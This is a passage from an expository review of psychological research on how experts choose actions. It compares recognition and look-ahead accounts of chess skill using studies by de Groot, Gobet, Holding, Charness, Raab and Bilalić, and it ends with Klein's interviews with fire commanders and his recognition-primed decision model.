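None of these players had to find a good move, so their results don't show whether they use the patterns to choose one. The simplified CHREST reproduces the effects of mirroring and randomising a board even though it stores no moves and couldn't play a game.

Holding noted that most chunks consist of pawns, which suggest few moves, and that the chunks in the 1973 study were too small to hold much information about a position. In his SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge) theory, players choose moves by looking ahead and judging the results, with the help of general knowledge that isn't tied to particular patterns.

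Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, conceded that the original theory had made chunks too small and long-term storage too slow, and said that templates had fixed both problems. They rejected the point about pawns, arguing that strong players can see from a pawn structure where their pieces belong, such as a knight in front of an isolated pawn, and that players often mention pawn structures when they think aloud. This is good evidence that pawns matter to players' plans, but weaker evidence that the particular chains Berliner recalled would have brought particular moves to mind.

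Gobet and Simon also thought that Holding had misread the theory as a denial of search, when Chase and Simon had said that recognition works on imagined positions too. They complained that SEEK has no mechanism for how a player knows where to search. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish that chunks are the missing mechanism.

In 1982, Holding and Robert Reynolds showed partly randomised positions to players rated from about 1000 to 2200. After a brief look, the stronger players recalled the positions no better than the weaker ones. But when asked to find the best move, the stronger players still searched more effectively and chose better moves.

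Gobet and Simon replied that a memory test on the starting position misses any patterns that players recognise later, in the positions they imagine. This is possible, but four plies into a line only a few pieces have moved, so most of the board is still scrambled. If recognition explains the result, it must rely on small patterns, such as a fork or an undefended piece, that can occur almost anywhere. Gobet and Simon allowed for this when they said that chunks tied to particular squares can lead to much more general ideas, such as an attack on the king. Alternatively, stronger players may be better at looking ahead and judging positions even without familiar patterns, as Holding believed. The experiment doesn't decide between these explanations, but it does show that the number of pieces a player can recall is a poor guide to how well they will choose a move in an unusual position.

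Another of Saariluoma's experiments, which Gobet and Simon cite in their reply, is better evidence that patterns affect choice as well as memory. He gave players problems that had two solutions, a familiar one and an unusual one that reached checkmate in fewer moves. The players tended to choose the familiar, longer solution.

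## Measurements of how far experts look ahead

If players choose moves mainly by recognition, strong players don't need to look much further ahead than weaker ones. De Groot found that masters didn't calculate deeper, though he had expected them to. His result became one of the main arguments for the chunking theory, and psychologists have disputed it ever since.

### De Groot's grandmasters and experts

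Alekhine was one of six grandmasters who thought aloud for de Groot between 1938 and 1943. Another was Max Euwe, also a world champion. De Groot tested weaker players too, down to club level, and asked everyone to choose a move as if they were playing in a tournament. Nineteen of the players analysed the position that Alekhine saw. De Groot had no tape recorder, so he wrote down their words by hand.

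He divided a typical session into three phases. First the player notes threats, possible plans and a few candidate moves, with little or no look-ahead. In the main phase the player investigates particular moves, and sometimes stops to redefine the problem. Finally he settles on one move and goes over the argument for it again.

De Groot's main comparison was between five grandmasters and five experts, who were strong amateurs about 400 Elo points weaker. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) gives the averages for Alekhine's position. The grandmasters examined 35 positions and the experts 31, and their deepest lines averaged 6.8 and 6.6 plies respectively. Yet the grandmasters chose much better moves, scoring 4.8 against 2.6 on a scale from 0 (a losing move) to 5 (the winning one). They also took less time, about ten minutes compared with the experts' thirteen.

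De Groot's sample of ten players is too small to show that depth doesn't matter. He didn't report average depth, but Holding later estimated it by dividing the number of positions by the number of lines each player began. His estimates were 5.4 plies for the grandmasters and 4.8 for the experts. With groups this small, the difference of 0.6 ply has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 plies, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with grandmasters looking two plies deeper.

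### One player's thirteen minutes

In 1986 Gobet gave the same chess position to 48 Swiss players and taped them. The recording of one player, a 24-year-old expert rated 2001, shows how progressive deepening works.

He spent the first two minutes assessing the position. White had an isolated pawn but active pieces, so he decided to avoid exchanges and attack on the king's side. When he then began looking at moves, most of his early lines stopped after a single ply, such as a rook move that would protect his knight or a pawn push to b4 on the queen's side.

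About eight minutes in, he considered moving his queen to d2. He first imagined Black doing nothing in reply, which chess researchers call a null move. He pictured exchanging some pieces and then bringing his queen and knight up to Black's king, and he liked the result. He immediately went back to the queen move, this time giving Black a sensible rook reply. He followed the exchanges for nine plies and found that Black would get play on the queenside.

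He then returned to the pawn push, which he had left about five minutes earlier. He now considered a reply by Black to this move too, and followed the line for another nine plies, to a position where his isolated pawn would need care. He played the push anyway. In all, he had begun twelve lines from eight different first moves.

He changed his mind on his second look at the queen move because he now included a reply that he had left out the first time. Charness found that null moves like his made up about a tenth of the moves that players considered, and Gobet and Charness report a similar figure from a later study. Null moves let a player find out with little effort what he would like to achieve before he works out whether the opponent can stop it. De Groot thought that players return to a move partly to spare their memory and partly because what they learn from one line can change their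 view of another.

Gobet gave the pawn push only one point out of five. The winning move was to capture Black's central knight with the bishop. The player missed it because that capture never occurred to him, though he imagined taking the same piece with his knight several times. Shallow search doesn't explain the mistake, since his longest lines were about as deep as an average master's, and Gobet points out that seeing that White is winning requires looking no more than nine plies ahead.

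### Small differences in depth

The Swiss players worked on the position for up to 30 minutes. Gobet sorted them into four groups of twelve by rating, and the table gives the group averages.

| | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen move (0–5) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Minutes spent taking stock | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
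| Positions examined | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
| Deepest line (plies) | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Average depth (plies) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Average depth rose with skill, by about 0.6 ply for every 200 Elo points. Charness found almost the same slope, 0.5 ply, in 1981 among players rated from about 1300 to 2000. But the deepest line and the number of positions did not differ reliably between the groups. The deepest line of all, 23 plies, came from a Class A player. Gobet suggests that he kept going because he couldn't judge the positions he reached until he arrived at a very simple endgame.

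(Gobet measured average depth by taking the longest branch of each line a player began, which gives lower figures than Holding's method. For the player described above, the two methods give 3.7 and 4.3 plies, so the averages in the table can't be compared directly with those for de Groot's players.)

Masters also concentrated on fewer moves. Their longest run of examining the same first move averaged 5.2 times, compared with 2.3 for Class B players. Weaker players more often left a move and came back to it later. This fits the recognition theory, which predicts that strong players quickly find the moves worth examining and stay with them.

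Average depth accounted for 19% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, and Elo rating for 29%. After Gobet controlled for average depth, deepest line and number of positions, rating still accounted for almost 18%. So something besides the reported amount and depth of search helped higher-rated players choose better moves. Gobet thinks recognition is probably part of the reason, but the experiment didn't measure recognition directly. The experiment also used only one position, and all the players had just had a short computer lesson on isolated pawns, though Gobet doubted that the lesson changed how they thought.

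The pattern is less clear among stronger players. Charness suggested that depth increases up to about expert level and then stays the same. He also followed one Canadian player for nine years as the player's rating rose from 1600 to 2300. The slopes from the group studies predict that his search would deepen by about two plies, but Charness found no significant change. In Saariluoma's study of tactical positions, players rated around 2200 searched most, examining 52 positions to an average depth of 5.1 moves. An international master and a grandmaster examined only 23 positions, to 3.6 moves. Campitelli and Gobet, however, concluded in *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004) that skilled players search more and deeper.

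These results conflict less if players look only as far ahead as they need to. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* tested this with problems about collecting gems, which required between one and eight steps of planning. For each level of difficulty, it compared people's first attempts with those of computer planners that looked a fixed number of steps ahead. People's attempts most often matched those of the planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. If chess players do the same, the depth they report depends on the position as well as on their ability. A grandmaster and a weaker player may both stop after five plies, the grandmaster because he already knows the answer and the weaker player because he has lost track.

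Spoken records are good evidence of which moves a player considered and in what order, since he is unlikely to name a move he hadn't thought of, but they are poor evidence of how far ahead he could have looked. Fine's objection about unreported calculations also applies here, because Gobet's players mentioned only about four positions a minute, and talking may have slowed them down or left no time to mention the rest.

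### Playing with less time

Researchers can test how much chess players depend on look-ahead by cutting the time they have for it and seeing how much worse they play. In 1988 Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall had two grandmasters grade moves from normal games and from blitz games, in which players had about five seconds per move. The masters still played relatively well in blitz, which counts against Fine's suggestion that apparent intuition is really fast calculation.

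The grading was probably too crude to support much of a conclusion. According to Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst, the grades didn't even distinguish masters from Class B players in normal games. A measure that misses a difference of several hundred Elo points could easily miss the harm done by playing fast.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, used game results instead. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, had played simultaneous matches against teams of four to eight strong players, mostly grandmasters or international masters. Because he had to divide his time between the boards, he had much less time per move than in a tournament. His results were only slightly worse than usual and would still have ranked him among about the top six players in the world. This gave some numerical support to Simon's remark that masters play only a little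 worse when they play fast.

Critics objected that Gobet and Simon had not reported how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet later supplied the figures in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, adding four more matches. Kasparov's median performance was 2682, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points, which is a lot of variation for a study whose conclusion depends on a small difference. The study also covers only one player, who may have been unusually good at playing fast.

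In 2003 Chabris and Hearst published a larger test. They compared rapid games that leading grandmasters had played at six Monaco tournaments, with less than 30 seconds per move on average, with the same players' classical games, at about three minutes per move. They used a chess program to count blunders, defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games. At 38 moves per game, a player would blunder about once every five classical games and once every four rapid games.

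Chabris and Hearst called the difference "definite and substantial" and took it as evidence that look-ahead is important. Gobet thought the same numbers supported recognition. The players had lost five-sixths of their thinking time, yet made only 36.5% more blunders, or fewer than two extra in every thousand moves. He argued that if search were the key to their skill, the increase should have been larger.

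Both sides expected players to do worse with less time, so the dispute is about how much worse, and neither theory gave a figure in advance. Gobet's expectation of a large increase is also doubtful. With b candidates per position there are about b^d lines to a depth of d plies, so a player with time for only a sixth as many reduces his depth by

ln 6 / ln b

plies. With three candidates per position, he loses about 1.6 plies. People don't search this evenly, but the formula shows why even a theory based entirely on search could predict a modest loss. Whether 1.6 plies should cause 36% more blunders or three times as many depends on how often the refutation of a move lies just beyond the reduced depth, and nobody had measured that.

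Counting blunders also misses most of what separates strong players. Gobet noted that top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through gross ones, and a threshold of 1.5 pawns detects only gross errors. He added that the 36% increase in blunders is hard to interpret without knowing how often weaker players blunder. If players rated 100 points lower blunder 36% more often, the increase reflects a small loss of skill, but if it takes a 400-point gap to produce that difference, look-ahead contributes a great deal.

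Experiments with time limits show how much extra thinking time helps, but not how a player uses the time he has. A grandmaster with 25 seconds can recognise a move and also check it several plies deep, so his good results fit recognition plus a short search as well as they fit recognition alone. Blitz at five seconds per move leaves less time for checking, but that experiment had the weakest measure of quality.

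### Inferring depth from moves

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated planning depth without relying on what players said. They used an extended version of noughts and crosses in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, enough to make planning hard, but its rules are simple enough for a model to predict people's moves.

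The model chooses a move by searching.

1. It scores a position by counting simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square free. The score is V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + noise, where each f is the count of one pattern and each w is the importance that the player gives it.
2. It scores the candidate moves in the current position and drops those with low scores.
3. It takes the most promising move, scores the opponent's replies and assumes that the opponent will choose the best one. If a move worth 2.3 turns out to allow a reply that reduces it to 0.3, another candidate may now look better.
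4. It keeps extending whichever line currently looks best for both sides, until it stops at a random moment and plays the move with the highest score.

Before each move, the model also ignores some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention.

The researchers first adjusted the model for each player until it gave that player's actual moves the highest possible probability. A larger search tree better fits a player who repeatedly blocks threats that become visible only after four plies, and a higher lapse rate better fits one who plans well but occasionally misses an obvious threat. The researchers then ran the adjusted model and defined the player's planning depth as the length of the line it rated best for both sides.

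Most estimates of planning depth were between four and six plies. Thirty people played five sessions, and their depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points from the first session to the last. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning, 46 to fewer lapses of attention, and none to better pattern weights. They also found that depth rose by a similar amount, about 0.9 ply over 100 games, among 1,000 users of a mobile app. These users did improve their pattern weights, perhaps because they started with worse ones.

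Independent evidence supports the model. It predicted the exact move that people made about 41% of the time, far more often than chance. Its search also tended to visit the squares that players looked at, as recorded by an eye tracker. When the researchers gave players 20 seconds per move instead of 5, their estimated depth rose by about 0.6 ply, as it should if the measure reflects the amount of thinking. Yet they didn't play better with the extra time. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit.

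The estimate of four to six plies is less certain than the finding that depth increases with practice. Players described shallower planning. The model adds noise at every step, so its later moves are much vaguer than its first few. It also stops at random, so it often continues after its choice is clear. When the researchers added a rule to stop it sooner, the estimated depths fell, but the effect of practice remained. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that the average player's fitted version of the original model extends its search tree 636 times per move. People are unlikely to go through hundreds of separate steps in the seconds a move takes, at least in any form they could report.

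Some of this apparent search could be recognition. If an experienced player has learned to see a certain arrangement of pieces as a win in five plies, a model without that pattern can reproduce the player's move only by searching five plies deep. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed that their method doesn't confuse depth with the weights of patterns already in the model, and that the result held for several versions of the model. But they acknowledged that they couldn't rule out that players use patterns the model lacks. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who adapted the model to study language models, note that a person's search tree can't be observed. A fitted model can show that people play as if they searched deeper with practice, but not that they do so step by step.

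The experiment also provides little evidence about masters, because its most practised laboratory players had only five sessions of experience, while a chess master has years. Gobet and Waters (2023) call the game relatively simple in *Searching for answers*. A simple game has fewer patterns to learn, so recognition has less chance to replace search.

### How recognition can deepen look-ahead

In a memory test by van Opheusden and colleagues, better players were especially good at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score positions. The researchers suggest that practice helps players see these patterns more clearly, which lets them judge more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

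Gobet had built a similar idea into SEARCH, a computer model he described in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997). SEARCH simulates how long each step of a chess player's thinking takes and how clearly he can picture an imagined position, and calculates how these limit the depth of his search. It doesn't play chess itself. Its main variable is the number of chunks the player knows.

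A line starts when a chunk or template suggests a move. If none does, the model uses slower general rules. The model takes two seconds to imagine each move, and the imagined position gradually becomes less clear. The line ends when the image is too vague, or when the model finds no further move or has evaluated the position. Evaluating a position by general rules takes ten seconds, as long as imagining five more plies, but a familiar pattern can supply an evaluation quickly.

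More chunks therefore affect depth in two opposite ways. They make it easier to search further, because moves come to mind faster and templates help keep the imagined position clear. According to Gobet and Simon, strong players also remember longer sequences of moves as single units, and this could carry them several plies ahead with little effort. But chunks also reduce the need to search further, because the player can judge a position earlier. In Gobet's simulations the first effect is stronger, so average depth keeps rising with skill, but by less and less. With 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's knowledge in the model, 62% of the moves come from templates, 23% from smaller chunks and 15% from general rules.

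This explains how depth could increase without being the main cause of better play. It would also help explain the small slopes in the chess studies. An experiment by Schultetus and Charness suggests that the influence also runs in the other direction. They repeated Holding and Reynolds's test with partly randomised positions, but asked for recall a second time, after the players had chosen a move. The stronger players recalled the positions no better than the weaker players the first time, but did better the second time. They had apparently learned new patterns while analysing the unfamiliar positions.

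Gobet's theory is harder to test among the strongest players. SEARCH predicts that their average depth still rises slightly with skill, and the low figures for Saariluoma's international master and grandmaster would then be chance variation in a small sample. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* uses the same template theory to explain a real decline in depth. In that paper, Gobet proposed that players search deeper as they learn which moves go with a pattern, then stop sooner once they also learn how to evaluate it. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need records from many grandmasters on positions of varying difficulty. De Groot persuaded six grandmasters to take part, but Gobet remarked that world-class players now cost more than researchers can afford.

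## Experiments on the first option experts think of

Psychologists use option-generation experiments to find out whether a grandmaster plays his first idea or quickly compares several, which results from fast games don't reveal. They show a participant a situation and ask him to name an action immediately, then any others worth considering, and finally the one he would choose. Judges or a chess engine then grade every option.

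Satisficing works well only if good options come to mind early. Suppose a player's first idea is sound 80% of the time, his second 60% and his third 40%, each independently of the others. If he always plays his first idea, he makes a sound move 80% of the time. If the order were reversed, he would do so only 40% of the time. If he thinks of all three and picks one at random, he makes a sound move 60% of the time. But if he can reliably tell sound moves from unsound ones, thinking of all three raises the figure to 95% (1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Whether extra options help or harm him therefore depends on how well he can judge them.

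### Early experiments in chess and handball

Gary Klein, who had led the fire study, studied the same question in chess. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) graded the moves that players thought of and concluded that skilled players think of their stronger moves first.

To judge experts' first moves, we need to compare the share of them that are good with the share of all legal moves that are good. In a quiet chess position, half the legal moves may be harmless, so someone choosing at random would often look competent. If only one legal move in ten is good, even a 50% success rate for first ideas is impressive.

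Johnson and Raab (2003) turned the idea into a heuristic in *Take The First* and tested it on handball players. According to take-the-first, people in a familiar task think of options roughly in order of quality, stop after a few, and choose the first. The players chose their first option more than 60% of the time, compared with the 25% to 33% expected if they had picked at random from lists of three or four.

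Players who named one or two options also made more correct decisions than those who named five or six. Johnson and Raab explain this as a "less-is-more" effect, in which later options are worse and a player who thinks of more of them may end up choosing one. But some situations have an obvious answer, and people will name few options there and get it right, so the correlation alone can't show that naming more options did any harm.

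Skill also seems to matter. In *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, Raab and Johnson (2007) followed handball players of different levels for two years. Raab has since cited the results as evidence that take-the-first requires a high level of expertise. *Do the best players "take-the-first"?* compared 86 expert and 83 near-expert young soccer players and found that the experts named fewer options and kept their first one more often.

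### Two experiments with the same four chess positions

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested 34 chess players, most of them at a European university championship in Budapest. Ten were masters with an average rating of 2506, fourteen were experts (2227) and ten were "advanced" players (1659). Each player saw four positions, two that called for a short forcing sequence and two that called for a long-term plan. For each one, the player had 15 seconds to write down the best move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and four more minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, with help from a chess engine, rated the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move).

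In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment online with 92 weaker players from the German chess association's mailing list, using the same positions, time limits and move ratings.

| | Medvegy and colleagues | Raab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 34 | 92 |
| Average number of options per position | 3.11 | 2.2 |
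| Average rating of fast moves | 3.05 | 2.32 |
| Average rating of slow moves | 3.36 | 2.93 |
| Did quality fall from the first option to later ones? | Only among masters | Not significantly |

In the first experiment, the masters' first moves were better than their second and third, as take-the-first predicts. The experts and advanced players showed no such decline, although many of them listed no second or third move, which makes a decline harder to detect. The masters' results are evidence that recognition brings up strong moves early, but they come from ten people and four positions.

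Together, the 34 players gave about eight different first moves per position, roughly a quarter of the legal moves in an average position. If each familiar pattern brought only one move to mind, players of similar strength should agree more often. They may have learned different patterns or noticed different parts of the board.

A move written down after 15 seconds may not be a player's first thought. In Gobet's SEARCH model, each imagined move takes two seconds, so by that estimate a player could imagine about seven moves before answering. But Medvegy and colleagues found in a pilot test that players needed the full 15 seconds just to take in the position. The players' "intuitive" choices are best understood as recognition, perhaps with a very short check.

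### What the replication found about first moves

In the larger experiment, first moves got slightly higher ratings than later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .159). Raab and colleagues conclude that the first option becomes reliably better only at higher levels of skill.

This may be right, but their test could have hidden a decline in move quality. They report F(3, 992), which corresponds to 996 moves counted separately, so the test apparently compared all first moves with all second, third and fourth moves, instead of comparing each player's own moves with each other. Stronger players listed more moves in this experiment, so they contributed more of the third and fourth ones. For example, if a weak player names one move worth 2 points and a strong player names two, worth 3 and then 2.5, the first and second moves both average 2.5, even though the strong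 player's second move is worse than the first.

The grading may also have blurred the order, because it was generous enough to give an excellent first idea and a poor second one similar scores. In one tactical position, the grandmasters gave 4 points out of 5 to a queen move that the engine scored 2.7 pawns below the best one.

Players kept their first move as their final choice in 37.3% of cases. Raab and colleagues take this, together with the short lists, as a sign that the players used take-the-first. But the figure is well below the 60% from handball. A player who chose at random from a list of 2.2 moves would keep the first at least 45% of the time, or about 31% if the 2.2 counts only the moves added after the first. The players therefore had no strong preference for their first idea.

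### Stronger players named more options

Players with higher ratings named more options, although Raab and colleagues had predicted that they would name fewer. The number of options correlated with official ratings at 0.25 and 0.30 in the two tactical positions, but the correlations in the other two positions were not significant. Correlations with ratings in very fast online games ranged from 0.28 to 0.44. In the first experiment, masters also named more options than advanced players, 3.58 on average compared with 2.75, but that difference could easily be chance.

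The 45-second limit may be part of the reason. Some of the German players complained that they hadn't had enough time to calculate and type in their moves, and people who are good at very fast chess may have entered more of the moves they thought of. The positions also had several reasonable moves, so a player who knew more patterns could name more of them.

The result also depends on asking people for a list. In Gobet's study, Swiss masters who analysed a position as they would in a game considered only about half as many different first moves as Class A players did. A master may be able to think of more good moves than a weaker player but still examine fewer when not asked to list them. This counts against the prediction that expertise shortens the list, but the recognition theory does not depend on that prediction. It requires the first few ideas to be good, however many more the player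 could produce.

### What extra time adds

The table in the 2026 paper suggests that players chose better moves when they had more time, although the abstract says intuitive choices "were not worse than deliberate ones". The average rating was 2.32 for moves made in 15 seconds and 2.93 for moves made with more time. It rose by 0.89 in tactical positions, from 2.22 to 3.11, and by 0.34 in strategic ones. The engine's scores also improved by about half a pawn.

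The table gives no significance test for the overall gain, because its tests compare tactical with strategic positions. But the published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. Even if the 92 players had supplied only one fast and one slow move each, and the two were unrelated, the gain divided by its standard error would be

0.61 / √((1.38² + 1.29²)/92) ≈ 3.1,

which is well beyond what chance would normally produce. Raab and colleagues also subtracted the fast ratings from the slow ones and found no significant effects, but it is hard to see how that analysis could make a gap of this size disappear. Their conclusion, too, says that players at this level need more time to calculate. The table and that conclusion are more convincing than the sentence in the abstract.

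It is still unclear whether masters choose better with extra time. Medvegy and colleagues found that extra time helped the experts and advanced players but not the masters, and argued that masters can trust their first choice. But the test of whether the benefit depended on skill fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07). The ten masters made 40 fast and 40 slow choices in total. If their ratings varied as much as everyone else's, the difference between their fast and slow choices has a margin of error of about half a point, so the experiment could have missed a benefit as large as the average gain of 0.31 for all players.

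Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, used tactical problems to compare the first move that players mentioned with the one they finally chose. Deliberation helped both the weaker group and the stronger one, whose average rating was 2194. The quality of the final move accounted for 15.2% of the variation in players' skill, about twice the 7.8% accounted for by the quality of the first move. This suggests that strong players have better first ideas and also get more out of thinking.

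Both percentages are small, so neither measure is very informative about an individual player. Players who think aloud often spend a minute or more assessing the position before they mention any move, so the first move they mention may already have benefited from some thought. Moxley and colleagues' comparison would then underestimate the value of deliberation.

Experiments test the effect of thinking time better than tournament data do, because the researcher sets the time. Tournament players decide for themselves when to think, and they think longest when the position is difficult or they don't like what they see. Hard positions therefore produce both long thinks and mistakes. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes an analysis of tournament data in which faster moves were better on average. That result seems to contradict the experiments, but the difficulty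 of the positions can explain it.

A much larger set of games supports satisficing, though not the claim that good ideas come first. In an NBER working paper, the economists Salant and Spenkuch modelled a player who considers moves in random order, judges each with some error, and takes the first that seems good enough. The errors are larger for complex moves, so the player sometimes rejects a good complex move or accepts a bad one. Hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players fitted the model: players chose the best move less often when it was complex, and inferior moves more often when those were complex. Both skill and extra time reduced these effects. So a player needs to judge moves well even if they come to mind in no useful order, and extra time apparently improves that judgement.

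### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Unlike the positions in these experiments, the problems used to study the Einstellung effect (German for "mental set") are designed to make a person's first idea misleading. The effect occurs when a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same long method. More than 80% then used that method on two more puzzles that had a much simpler solution. When he gave them a puzzle that only the simple method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't practised the long method.

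Saariluoma had found the same effect in chess, but he had tested few strong players. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) measured it in players ranging from candidate masters (rated 2000 to 2200) to grandmasters. The first position contained a five-move smothered mate, a famous queen sacrifice that every serious player learns early, and a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter one. A second experiment used four ordinary tactical positions and asked for the best move within five minutes.

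The table gives the percentage of players who found the better solution. Weaker players saw only the altered positions, to show how hard the solution was without the distraction. For candidate masters and above, the altered-position figures cover only players who had missed the solution the first time.

| | Short mate, smothered mate available | Short mate, smothered mate removed | Four positions, familiar solution available | Four positions, familiar solution removed |
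|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100 | – | 92 (with international masters) | 100 |
| International masters | 50 | 100 | 92 (with grandmasters) | 100 |
| Masters | 18 | 100 | 69 | 100 |
| Candidate masters | 0 | 100 | 35 | 100 |
| Class A | – | 63 | – | 91 |
| Class B | – | 13 | – | 66 |
| Class C | – | 0 | – | 47 |

When the familiar mate was available, masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. Bilalić and colleagues estimated the loss at about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. Twelve other strong players who had seen both solutions did not expect this, and guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate.

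Every player in the first experiment, including the grandmasters, noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The grandmasters found it after a median of seven seconds, while the unsuccessful players gave up after eight or nine. Because the unsuccessful players looked for as long as the successful ones, Bilalić and colleagues infer that they didn't fail for lack of effort. Bilalić and colleagues think the best players had stored the rarer pattern behind the shorter solution more firmly and so retrieved it sooner.

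But the unsuccessful players needed much more time once the smothered mate was gone. International masters took 23 seconds on average to find the short mate, masters 44 seconds and candidate masters two minutes, even though they had just studied almost the same position. So when they stopped after nine seconds, it was well before they could expect to find it. They had unlimited time, but the familiar solution probably kept them from finding the shorter one partly by making further search seem unnecessary.

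The Einstellung effect did little harm in that position, since a forced mate in five wins as surely as a mate in three. In the second experiment, the familiar moves also led to a clear advantage, though a smaller one than the best moves. By Simon's standard, the players had satisficed successfully. The effect is therefore good evidence that experts who rely on recognition and a brief check often miss the best option, but much weaker evidence that they choose bad ones.

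The second experiment also showed that stronger players were more likely to see the best move immediately and, if they missed it at first, more likely to find it by looking further. International masters and grandmasters saw it immediately in half of the cases, masters in a quarter and candidate masters in 9%. In the three positions where anyone saw it immediately, international masters and grandmasters who missed it at first found it later in 11 of 12 cases, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

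In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested twelve specialists in a single opening to try to reduce the advantage of familiarity. The first position called for a well-known pawn advance. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the advance no longer worked. All twelve solved both. In the third position, the bishop stayed where it was in the second, but a knight had also moved and the advance worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most of those who failed had thought of the right plan but rejected it because of the bishop. The successful grandmasters weren't satisfied with the alternatives, so they went back to the advance, analysed it further and saw that the knight's new square made it work.

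## Interviews with fire commanders and the recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues asked fire officers to reconstruct decisions they had already made, because researchers can't present a burning building and grade an officer's first idea as they can with a chess position. The US Army paid for the interviews, which took place in 1985. The researchers also tried riding along on emergency calls, but serious fires were too rare to make this worthwhile.

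The fire commanders rarely reported comparing options. The researchers had expected them to cope with time pressure by comparing only two options instead of many. This hypothesis had seemed radical to the researchers, but it proved too conservative.

### Twenty-six officers and 156 decision points

The 26 officers had served for 23 years on average, and none for less than 12. They described 32 incidents that had been challenging or unusual in some way: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. (The researchers counted a week-long fire at an oil pumping station as three incidents, and it supplied 22 of the 156 decision points.)

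Each interview lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then worked out a timeline with him, noting what he knew at each moment. Finally, they went back over his main decisions and asked what he was trying to achieve, what other options he had considered, how he had chosen, how long that took, and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong.

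The researchers counted a decision point whenever the officer could have taken another course of action, even if the officer had not thought of it. They found about five decision points per incident and sorted them by how the officer had chosen.

| How the officer chose | All decision points | Without the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation | 127 (81%) | 117 (87%) |
| Constructed a new option | 11 (7%) | 7 (5%) |
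| Deliberated between options | 18 (12%) | 10 (7%) |
| Total | 156 | 134 |

In the largest group, the officer saw the situation as typical of a kind he had met many times and knew what to do. Klein and colleagues called this matching to a prototype, a blend of many similar experiences. They had expected officers to think of particular past fires, but this happened at only three of the 127 points. In one case, an officer noticed a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

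Officers constructed a new option when the situation was unfamiliar. When they deliberated, they usually compared two or more options on a single consideration, such as safety or time. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He chose a ladder over what was left of the staircase because it was safer. Another was worried about gas leaking into an empty house, but decided against breaking in because he didn't want people to see firefighters as "ax-wielding morons".

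Officers reported making 122 of the 156 decisions (78%) in less than a minute. They found such short times hard to estimate, and Klein and colleagues coded "immediately" as under a minute. The estimates also leave out the time officers spent working out what was happening, which the researchers admitted was often the most important part of the decision. Officers may therefore have spent much longer thinking about the fire than choosing an action.

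### What recognition gives the commander

Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, used one of the fires to explain what an officer gains by recognising a situation. The commander found a laundry chute burning in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. He had seen no smoke from the front, so he judged that the fire had only just started. Recognising it as a fire in a vertical shaft gave him four things:

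- a goal he could realistically achieve, which was to put the fire out before it spread
- the cue that mattered most, which was how far up the chute the fire had climbed
- an expectation that his crews could get above it in time
- a typical action, which was to send them upstairs with hoses

The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. The commander went back to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the roof. He realised that the fire had reached the top floor and was pushing smoke along the corridor. His goal was now to get people out. The front stairs, which hadn't mattered before, became the main escape route. He thought the fire might spread too fast for a complete evacuation, so he called for more crews and ordered a search of the building. According to Klein and colleagues, the new action was obvious once he saw the situation differently, so he didn't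 weigh firefighting against evacuation.

The RPD model generalises from cases like this.

1. The decision maker recognises the type of situation, and with it the goals, cues, expectations and typical action.
2. If he has no time to think further, he carries out the typical action.
3. If he has time, he imagines carrying it out. He goes ahead if it seems to work, changes it if it nearly works, and otherwise rejects it and considers the next most typical action.
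4. He watches whether events match his expectations. If they don't, he reconsiders what kind of situation he is in.

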